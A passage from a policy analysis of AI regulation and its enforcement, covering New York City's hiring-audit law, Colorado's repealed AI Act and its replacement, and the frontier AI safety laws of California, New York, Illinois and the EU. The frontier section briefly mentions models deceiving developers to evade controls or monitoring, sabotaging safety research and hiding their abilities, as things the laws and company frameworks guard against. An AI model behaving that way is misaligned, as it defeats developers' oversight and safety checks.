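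Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, and DLA Piper gave similar advice. Both firms stand to gain from worried clients. Still, their advice shows that a critical audit can restore some expectation of punishment before an agency has punished anyone.

### A new commissioner

In 2026 the department changed direction under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that eventually brought cases over Safe Harbor. WilmerHale reports that the department has more money and staff, has a new research and data analysis division, and counts algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

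No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by late November 2026. If one does, employers' response would help show how long the damage from early neglect lasts. French websites added buttons for refusing cookies within months of two large fines, but anyone could see whether a site had done so. New York employers could respond to a fine by commissioning audits or by deciding that their tools only advise and so fall outside the law. A count of published audits would miss the second response.

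### Dropping the software

Some employers changed their behaviour without any enforcement. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that some employers had stopped using AI in hiring because of the law. This is one lawyer's account of an unknown number of firms, but it is plausible because giving up a tool removes the cost of the audit and the risk of publishing a bad result.

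Supporters of expressive theories could count this as a success for a law that nobody enforced. It is less clear that applicants benefited. Some of Schulman's clients had hoped AI would lead them to candidates they would otherwise have missed, and feared that their old methods would reach a less diverse group. The law was also meant to make employers test and improve their software, and an employer that stops using the software does neither. The employers that react to an unenforced law are also probably the cautious ones, whose tools may not have been the worst.

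### What later lawmakers kept

Connecticut borrowed most directly from New York. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the hiring provisions of SB5, a broad state AI law, as derived from laws such as Local Law 144. From October 2027, employers will have to tell applicants and employees which tool they use, what it is for and what personal data it analyses. The law does not require an audit. It covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so employers cannot avoid it by giving something else equal weight, as they can under New York's law. Employers will still be the first to judge whether their tools are covered.

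Connecticut's legislators may have dropped the audit because it had worked badly in New York. But they also removed other duties from earlier versions of the bill, such as giving rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which looks more like ordinary bargaining. Courts may still consider an employer's bias tests when they judge a discrimination claim. This could encourage employers to test without a regulator, or lead to symbolic compliance if judges credit tests without checking their quality.

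Since January 2026, an Illinois employer has broken civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, whatever its intentions. This fills the largest gap in New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates the publication of audit results but not the results themselves, although New York's other discrimination laws already covered some of the same ground. The Illinois law also requires employers to tell employees when they use AI, but it leaves the details to the state's human rights department. As of June 2026 the department had postponed its rules, so officials are not yet ready to apply this requirement in full. Colorado's law on automated decisions, passed in 2024, went well beyond hiring.

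None of this suggests that New York's experience made legislators elsewhere less willing to regulate AI in hiring. It may have made them less willing to require audits, though Connecticut is only one case. The dates also don't show that Local Law 144 caused the later laws, since Illinois was regulating AI in hiring before New York did.

New York has continued to legislate, and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) summarises a bill to create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. Hoodline reports that supporters present the bill as an answer to the failures the Comptroller's audit exposed. The stepping-stone claim predicts this sequence, in which a weak law fails publicly and a proposal to repair it follows. However, the new office would still depend on people knowing they have something to complain about.

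The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) shows a less visible form of influence. It orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees and borrows the 2021 law's definition of a hiring tool. The bill as introduced would have put the department on a task force about AI and the city's workforce, but Mayuga testified that the department was no expert on the subject and deferred to the technology office. The final version gave the study to the city's technology department. Because the department had struggled to enforce the 2021 law, its response fits Bottoms and Tankebe's idea that officials can lose confidence in their own authority. A modest agency short of staff might have said the same without that experience.

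### Who could have become cynical

Few New Yorkers seem to know the law exists, so most have had little chance to lose respect for it over its neglect. The Comptroller's auditors found the department had done very little to publicise it, and the students found notices to candidates from only 13 of 391 employers. The cookie banners, by contrast, irritated people who had never heard of the ePrivacy Directive.

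People who did hear about the law may have trusted it too much. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news stories saying that companies would have to show that their software "isn't sexist or racist", but the law only requires them to publish figures. Later coverage reported that everyone ignored it. The early stories could cause the false reassurance that Murray Edelman described, and the later ones could cause cynicism, but both probably reached a limited audience. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* still described the law as "a first-in-the-nation" effort against discrimination in hiring.

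Employers' lawyers, software vendors and auditors know the law's record much better, and the same department may soon provide a test of whether that record affects compliance with a new rule. WilmerHale reports that the City Council has passed a ban on personalised pricing, where a company uses data about customers to charge them different prices. Some of the companies it affects will also hire in New York. If those that ignored the audit rule also ignored the pricing ban more often than similar companies elsewhere that had never faced such a rule, that would be the kind of spillover the erosion claim depends on. Compliance, though, might only show that companies take Levine more seriously than the department's earlier leaders.

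## Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it took effect

Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 artificial intelligence law, Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205), before the law's duties began, so no company ever broke it. The law was more demanding than New York City's, which was in force but hardly applied by the city's agency. SB 24-205 was deferred for two years while the governor who had signed it and the attorney general who was to enforce it both asked for changes.

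### A strict law, signed with reservations

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI, meaning any system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. It would have required the companies that develop these systems and the companies that use them (deployers) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes, assess the impact of their systems, tell people when AI was making such a decision and let them appeal. Developers would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general if they discovered that a system had probably caused discrimination, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026).

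The House passed the bill 41 to 22, with about six Democrats and most Republicans opposed, and the Senate passed it 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Industry groups, including the Consumer Technology Association, urged Governor Jared Polis to reject it. Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 but worried that it could stifle innovation. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quotes him advising industry leaders and others to use the time before the start date to "fine tune the provisions". Opponents therefore knew from the day he signed it that the text was open to negotiation.

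### Postponement, a lawsuit and a stay

Attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 session. Polis called a special session in August, partly to try again, but legislators only moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Also in August, Attorney General Phil Weiser called the bill "really problematic", which xAI (2026) quoted in its complaint against the state.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the law violated free speech, due process and equal protection, and regulated business outside Colorado. One of its targets was an exemption for treating people differently in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which xAI regarded as a licence to discriminate. The US Department of Justice joined the suit on 24 April. It argued that deployers who feared liability would adjust their systems by race or sex whenever the results differed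 between groups. Proskauer (2026), a law firm, thought this was the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law since President Trump's executive order on the subject.

Weiser joined xAI in asking for a pause. According to the National Law Review, his office promised not to write rules or enforce the law until the legislative session and any resulting rulemaking were over. The court granted the request on 27 April. Its order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general even from opening an investigation.

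A working group that Polis had set up delivered a draft replacement in March, but no legislator had introduced a bill by late April. The legislature then passed Senate Bill 26-189 (SB 26-189) before the session ended on 13 May. Polis signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the new law dropped and kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the old text and puts a narrower law in its place.

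| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision |
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Required of deployers | Dropped |
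| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
| Notice to the people affected | Required | Required, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Challenging a decision | Appeal | Correction of personal data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

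The new law also requires developers to give deployers information about a tool's limits and training data, and both must keep records for three years. It exempts most health-care organisations except in hiring, and treats insurers covered by a separate Colorado law on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business.

Sponsors presented the change as a correction. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the first, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). His co-sponsor, Senate President James Coleman, said he applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing, then got the same job two weeks later as James. In a statement from the Colorado Senate Democrats, Coleman said the bill protects consumers and is "reasonable for businesses to comply with".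 Polis, who signed another deregulatory law the same day, talked about lowering the cost of doing business.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements, exempted many of the organisations most likely to use these tools, and left individuals unable to sue under the act.

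Still, the weaker law is easier to check. An investigator needs only the date of the decision and a copy of the letter to see whether a lender sent an explanation within 30 days. Deciding whether the lender took reasonable care requires judging the quality of its testing, and no agreed standard exists for that. Colorado repealed the duty before the impact assessments could show results, but Lauren Edelman's research gives a reason to doubt how much they would have achieved. She found that employers often met vague duties with procedures that changed little.

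### Closing New York's loophole

The draft rules for SB 26-189 address a weakness that made New York City's audit rule hard to enforce. New York's rule may not cover a résumé-scoring tool if the score counts equally with an interview. Colorado's law covers such a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

The attorney general's October draft goes further. It presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. If a recruiter sees that the software ranked an applicant low and then rejects the applicant, the employer has to show that the recruiter decided independently. Under New York's rules, an outsider would have to prove how much the recruiter relied on the ranking.

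The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wants the state to remove this presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the Chamber that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is a fair objection to the presumption as a test of what really happened, but the presumption also helps enforcement by putting the burden of proof on the only party with the evidence.

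The presumption does not solve New York's other problem, which is that applicants who receive no notice have nothing to report. The attorney general would have to request the employer's records without having received a complaint.

### Thin resources and a long grace period

The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year. It assumed that the law, which covers hiring, lending, housing, education and public benefits, would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days' work a week. This is a small improvement on New York, whose department had received no new resources.

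SB 26-189 makes a violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act and sets no penalty of its own. The same act governed penalties under the earlier law, and JURIST reported those penalties as $20,000 per violation. Three penalties of that size would exceed the department's yearly appropriation.

Until 2030, however, many companies will be able to avoid a penalty by correcting the violation. If the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, the company gets a notice and 60 days to make it. A company that never sent explanations could start sending them on day 59 and pay nothing. The attorney general can skip the notice and the 60 days for knowing or repeated violations, which should stop a company from ignoring the law on its lawyers' advice until a notice arrives. The Chamber wants the rules to limit this exception to systemic or uncorrected failures, which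 would restore some of the incentive to wait.

From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has brought and how many companies failed to fix a problem in time. Such figures would have exposed New York's inactivity much sooner. But the reporting duty expires on 1 January 2030, along with the grace period in the same subsection, so the law guarantees only two reports.

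The April court order may postpone enforcement further, because it also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the 2026 session. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general can never pursue violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterward. If the state adopted the rules on 15 December and the court ruled on 1 April, companies could ignore the law until 15 April without risking a penalty from the attorney general. xAI had not filed its request by mid-November. The order does not cover what happens if xAI never files, and EPIC notes that the repeal may have removed the basis for some or all of xAI's claims.

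In a letter accompanying the October draft, Weiser's office said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber was not satisfied, because a policy statement does not bind the attorney general and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. It asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the first duties apply.

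### The cost of preparing early

SB 24-205 cannot have eroded respect for later laws in the usual way, by being ignored, because its duties never applied. But companies could have learned from it that a law may never take effect in the form in which it passed.

In spring 2026 Proskauer was still telling employers to prepare as though the act would take effect on 30 June. Employers that followed such advice can still use some of their work, such as lists of their AI tools, draft notices and appeals processes. The risk programmes and impact assessments are no longer required, though tests for bias may still help a company avoid a discrimination claim. Nobody has published a total for what companies spent or lost.

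The repeal could make companies slower to prepare for the next law. Suppose preparing early costs a company $100,000 and preparing at the last minute costs $150,000. If the company thinks there is a 90% chance that the law will start as written, waiting has an expected cost of $135,000, so it prepares early. If Colorado's repeal lowers that estimate to 50%, the expected cost of waiting falls to $75,000, so it waits. It will wait whenever its estimate is below two-thirds. This calculation overstates the loss from preparing early when some of the work carries over to a replacement law, as it did in Colorado.

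A company that waits has broken no law and may accept that the legislature is entitled to regulate it. The damage is to companies' belief that a law will take effect on schedule, which is separate from legitimacy and enforcement credibility. This damage can grow, because companies that have not prepared will ask for another postponement, and each postponement makes waiting look wiser. The Chamber's request for 12 more months fits this pattern, although the Chamber also reasonably complained that the final rules would appear only shortly before they took effect.

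The Chamber's conduct is also evidence against a general loss of respect. It commented on two drafts and disputed details as small as the deadline for answering a request for data. A federation whose members expected to ignore the law would have had less reason to do so.

### Whether the first law helped the second

Colorado's laws came in the opposite order from the one the stepping-stone claim predicts. A looser version fits better, because the 2024 law may have made it possible to pass a lasting law on automated decisions.

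An industry that dislikes regulation would normally prefer no law to a mild one. But SB 24-205 was already on the books, so blocking the milder SB 26-189 in 2026 meant keeping the strict law. Companies that would have fought SB 26-189 in 2024 therefore had a reason to accept it two years later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the bill passed both houses with an overwhelming majority. The bill's listed sponsors include Cleave Simpson, the Republican leader in the Senate.

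The threat was weaker than it looks because, before the bill passed, the attorney general had agreed not to enforce the old law. Legislators could also have postponed that law again, as they had in 2025. Colorado might still have adopted a law if the 2024 bill had failed, since Connecticut and Illinois adopted rules on AI in hiring and California's privacy agency wrote its own on automated decisions.

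The new law is broader in some ways than California's rules, which exempt smaller businesses and apply only where software makes a decision without real human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law has no size threshold, covers non-profits and applies even to tools that only assist a person. PPC Land (2026) called it the most detailed law on automated decisions that any state legislature had passed so far that year.

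Campaigners are trying to use the rules to recover some of what they lost. EPIC and two other groups asked the attorney general to require risk assessments before companies use these tools, but the rules can only implement and clarify the statute, so they may not be able to go that far. The August draft extended duties to "midstream" developers, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). In October, however, EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

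The 2024 law left little to build on. By the time of the repeal, the state had not begun to write rules for it, let alone set up an authority like those Europe's data-protection directive left behind. Nobody had yet received a notice or won an appeal under the law, so its defenders could describe only benefits it might bring, while companies already knew what it would cost them.

### Lobbying, cost and federal pressure

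Several things weakened SB 24-205 at the same time, and their order helps somewhat to separate their effects. Complaints about cost and complexity began before Polis signed the bill, so they cannot have resulted from any failure to enforce it. The working group delivered its framework in March 2026, a few weeks before xAI sued, so the idea of a narrower law did not come from the lawsuit, though the lawsuit probably made the legislature act faster.

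The timing of federal influence is harder to establish. Before the working group had finished, President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Polis needed little persuading, since he had publicly supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed.

Loss of legitimacy may have played some part. xAI and the Justice Department attacked the law's legitimacy in the ordinary sense by arguing that Colorado had no right to impose these duties. But they objected to its content, and would presumably have objected more strongly if the state had enforced it. Weiser's criticism may have done more damage, because companies have less reason to respect a law when the official who would enforce it calls it problematic. No published survey shows whether companies reacted this way, and they also wanted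 a law that cost less to comply with.

Carbonara and colleagues' warning about delayed penalties applies here, except that opponents of Colorado's law used the delay to get it changed and never needed to violate it.

The effect on other states is also uncertain. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) treats the new law as an improvement because it shifts the focus from the technology itself to its effects on people. A legislator elsewhere could as easily conclude that a broad duty of care leads to a lawsuit and two years of lobbying. Connecticut's law focuses on notices, much like Colorado's replacement, but it uses the "substantial factor" test that Colorado abandoned. The two legislatures dealt with many of the same companies, so the similarities could reflect similar lobbying as easily as Connecticut learning from Colorado.

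## Frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Colorado's first AI law required companies to take reasonable care, but there was no agreed way to measure whether they had. Lawmakers writing rules for frontier AI faced a harder version of this problem, because even the developers cannot reliably measure how dangerous their models are. California, New York and Illinois responded by requiring developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The European Union also requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks.

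### What the four laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first and took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a general-purpose model, but it places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The developer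 must follow its framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model and report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act borrow most of California's law. The size thresholds are materially identical in all three states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

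The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, must also test and secure the models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models.

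| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, but fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Who can seek or impose the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
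| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Promises and measurements

Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a framework or a report on a new model, and officials can check whether a company has registered in New York or Illinois. These duties resemble New York City's rule that employers post their audits, but frontier developers are few and well known, so a missing document is much easier to notice.

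It is hard to check whether a developer has reduced the risk of a catastrophe enough, because there is no accepted test for whether a model would help an amateur build a biological weapon, or for how much a given safeguard lowers that chance. California, New York and Illinois largely avoid the question. Their laws require a developer to describe its approach to setting danger thresholds but do not specify the thresholds. California's legislators wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they put this in the introductory findings of SB 53 and did not make due care a duty.

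The requirement that developers follow their own frameworks falls between these two kinds of duty. Outsiders can read a company's promise, but they often need inside information to tell whether the company kept it. Developers also partly control the standard, because they can materially change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore avoid a breach by either adding a promised safeguard or withdrawing the promise.

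A duty to keep a promise can also be harder on a careful company than on a careless one. Suppose one developer promises outside testing before every release and another promises only to consider it. If both skip the testing, the Attorney General has a case only against the first, though customers or journalists may notice that the second's framework is weaker. Developers' lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, much as employers preferred flexible procedures in Lauren Edelman's study of civil rights law.

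A company cannot escape the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk by promising less. To enforce that duty, however, the Commission would have to show that the company's efforts fell short, and there is no settled way to measure them.

### What stays secret

Incident reports are the main way officials would learn of a breach or near miss, but the public will see little of them because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Reportable incidents should be rare, so the first report could well show none.

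A total of zero reports would be as hard to interpret as the empty returns from Illinois employers. It might mean that nothing went wrong, that developers failed to notice an incident, or that developers, who make the initial judgement, decided an incident did not raise the risk "materially".

Developers must also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These too are confidential. The summaries partly answer the complaint that outsiders cannot see internal use, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to inspect the models or demand the full assessments.

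Employees may be better placed to reveal a breach. The California and Illinois laws protect safety staff who report violations, while in New York they must rely on general labour law. In California, a worker who suffers retaliation can sue. If the worker shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. If 40 people know that a company skipped a required test, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 55% chance that at least one does. If only five people know, the chance is about 10%. The protection is therefore more useful against a practice that many staff can see than against a decision by a few executives. It also covers only employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents, though general whistleblower law still protects the others.

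Null compliance is still a problem here, though less so than in hiring. Outsiders usually don't know how much computing power went into a model, and California keeps no register of the developers it covers. Under SB 53, the state's technology department is to consider definitions that outsiders can verify. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to file yearly statements and the state to publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone who expects a company to be on the list can then ask why it is missing.

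### The first alleged breach

California's law had been in effect for about six weeks when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

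OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. The company admitted that its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, thought the original wording was clear and that OpenAI should have either followed it or changed it before the release.

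The case involves two disputes, and only the second depends on unsettled science. The first is what OpenAI's framework required, which a court could decide by reading it and hearing how the company had applied it before. If the framework required the safeguards for any model with high cyber risk, the only remaining question would be whether OpenAI had used them, which its records should show. If OpenAI's reading is right, the second dispute is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no definitive test for this and relies on substitutes and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

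SB 53 would make the first kind of case fairly easy to bring. It excuses a misleading statement that the developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A sincere misreading might reduce the penalty, which depends on severity, but would not necessarily prevent one.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Such silence is normal and protects companies from publicity over weak complaints, but it leaves other developers unable to tell an active case from an ignored one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". If officials let a breach of such a modest law pass without explanation, developers would have little reason to expect better enforcement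 of a demanding one. But the first very large GDPR fine came eight months after the regulation began to apply, so a few months without a public case would not be evidence of neglect.

California's penalty is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. Even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, more than the state's highest penalty for one violation. Unlike New York City's hiring law, SB 53 does not say that each day of a breach counts separately. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million. A developer that would lose weeks of sales by delaying a model has little financial reason to fear the California fine, though it could lose customers and investors if a court found that it had broken its safety promises.

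### Staff and money

Unlike New York City, California planned to pay for enforcement. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's request for eight posts at the Department of Justice, costing $2.2 million in the first year, and two at the Office of Emergency Services, costing $618,000. The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both requests. Their combined cost is about 60 times what Colorado set aside for its new law on automated decisions, which covers far more companies.

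The money was for the financial year beginning in July 2026, six months after the duties began, so the eight posts were still a proposal when the Midas Project made its allegation in February. The Department of Justice had warned in August 2025 that it could not absorb the cost and would need new funding to implement the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Late changes to the bill also gave the Office of Emergency Services the job of receiving incident reports, which the fiscal analysis had not costed. The office mainly handles disasters such as wildfires, and the two new posts would join a staff of about 1,900.

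New York will create an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the office can write rules, including new reporting duties. It can also fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement, and the Attorney General handles more serious breaches. The power to add requirements without new legislation is useful because AI changes quickly.

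Illinois has dealt with the funding problem most directly. Large developers must each pay a proportional share of the state's costs of running the law, and the state recovers any shortfall in later bills to them. If the work cost $3 million a year and six companies were covered, each would pay $500,000, at most 0.1% of its revenue. The agency will depend less on yearly appropriations than New York City's consumer department did, although someone must still decide how much enforcement to fund. The fees cover the agency's work, but the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the larger penalties, has a separate budget.

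### Audits that California dropped and Illinois adopted

SB 53 requires less than two earlier proposals did. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have created a state board for frontier models and required testing before developers could train or release them. He objected that it singled out models by size and ignored how people used them, and he appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement. The July 2025 version of SB 53 still required yearly independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped the audits and made other changes to address opponents' concerns. The highest fine fell to $1 million.

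The narrower law passed, and other states copied it. Newsom had presented it as a blueprint for them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Less than ten months after he signed it, Illinois adopted much of its text and added the audits. The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk.

This is some of the clearest evidence for the stepping-stone claim, because the influence is visible in the wording. A plausible mechanism is that the first law lowers the cost of complying with the second. A developer that has already written a framework for California can reuse it in Illinois, and Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments until the audits begin. Companies therefore have less reason to oppose the second law than the first. Enforcement cannot explain the sequence, because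 Illinois legislators had no public record of California punishing anyone. They may have wanted audits anyway, but they did not have to draft the rest of the law or persuade companies that it was workable.

A modest first law can also limit a later one, as happened in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, writing that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments aligned it with California's SB 53, without which Hochul would have had no milder law to point to. The original would have let New York's Attorney General read developers' unredacted safety plans, while the final version sends reports to a new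 office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York did keep its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its higher fines for repeat offenders.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. From 2028, an auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot tie payment to the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Failing to have an audit is a violation, so the Attorney General would not need to prove that anything dangerous had happened.

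The audits could partly settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor could check OpenAI's records to see how staff had interpreted the framework before the release. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a company with vague commitments could receive an excellent report.

Frontier AI audits share some weaknesses with New York City's bias audits. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises. The state does not license auditors. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but these hardly exist yet for frontier AI safety. Latham & Watkins expects few suitable auditors at first, because financial auditors lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence.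 Officials may see little more than the public does, because the developer may redact the copy it gives them on request. If such audits become routine and no one tests their quality, judges could come to treat them as proof of safety, which is the kind of symbolic compliance Lauren Edelman described.

### Europe's year without fines

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models became binding on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaches until 2 August 2026. The duties in Colorado's law, by contrast, never took effect.

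In Carbonara and colleagues' model, such a gap gives opponents time to organise before a penalty can deter them. But the companies mostly cooperated. The Commission had published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that turns the Act's broad duties into steps such as defining risk levels and reporting incidents by set deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

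The expressive effect of an unenforced law does not explain all of this. The companies knew when the fines would start, and signing gave them a recognised way to show compliance. Several had already published safety frameworks. Still, the code shows how officials can make a vague duty easier to check before the science is settled. A regulator can ask whether a signatory carried out the evaluation it agreed to, even if nobody knows how much that evaluation reduces the risk.

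The Commission also has powers that the American states lack. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, order a developer to withdraw it. The office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, though they also handle research funding and industrial policy. By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to issue fines under the AI Act for four months. It took two years to go from opening a case against X, Elon Musk's social network, to issuing its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, so it is too early to call the AI Act's enforcement weak.

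The EU has already postponed another part of the Act, the "high-risk" duties for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education, which were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025, after dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause, a Commission spokesman ruled one out. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and the Council and Parliament agreed to one in 2026. The duties now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already face EU safety rules. The main reason given was that the technical standards that companies needed were late. Some member states had also not appointed supervisory authorities, and the Commission wanted to reduce costs for business.

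The first two reasons are sound. Without standards, companies and inspectors would have disagreed about what compliance meant, and countries with no authority would have had no inspectors. Starting on time could have produced the kind of neglected rule that, under the erosion claim, weakens the legitimacy of later regulation. But a company that believed the spokesman and prepared for 2026 spent money earlier than it had to and, as in Colorado, may wait longer next time.

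The delay did not apply to the duties on frontier models, where the science is at least as unsettled. This is probably partly because developers already had the code of practice to follow. It is also much easier to prepare a few AI developers than every employer and bank that uses high-risk software.

### Federal pressure on state laws

The federal government could challenge all of the state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI regulation (PYMNTS, *New York Join California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). Illinois also acted despite the administration's strong opposition (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Federal opposition has not stopped state legislators and may have encouraged them to act together. Dougherty (2026) reports that the Illinois law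 is part of an effort to build a national standard through the states, and that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

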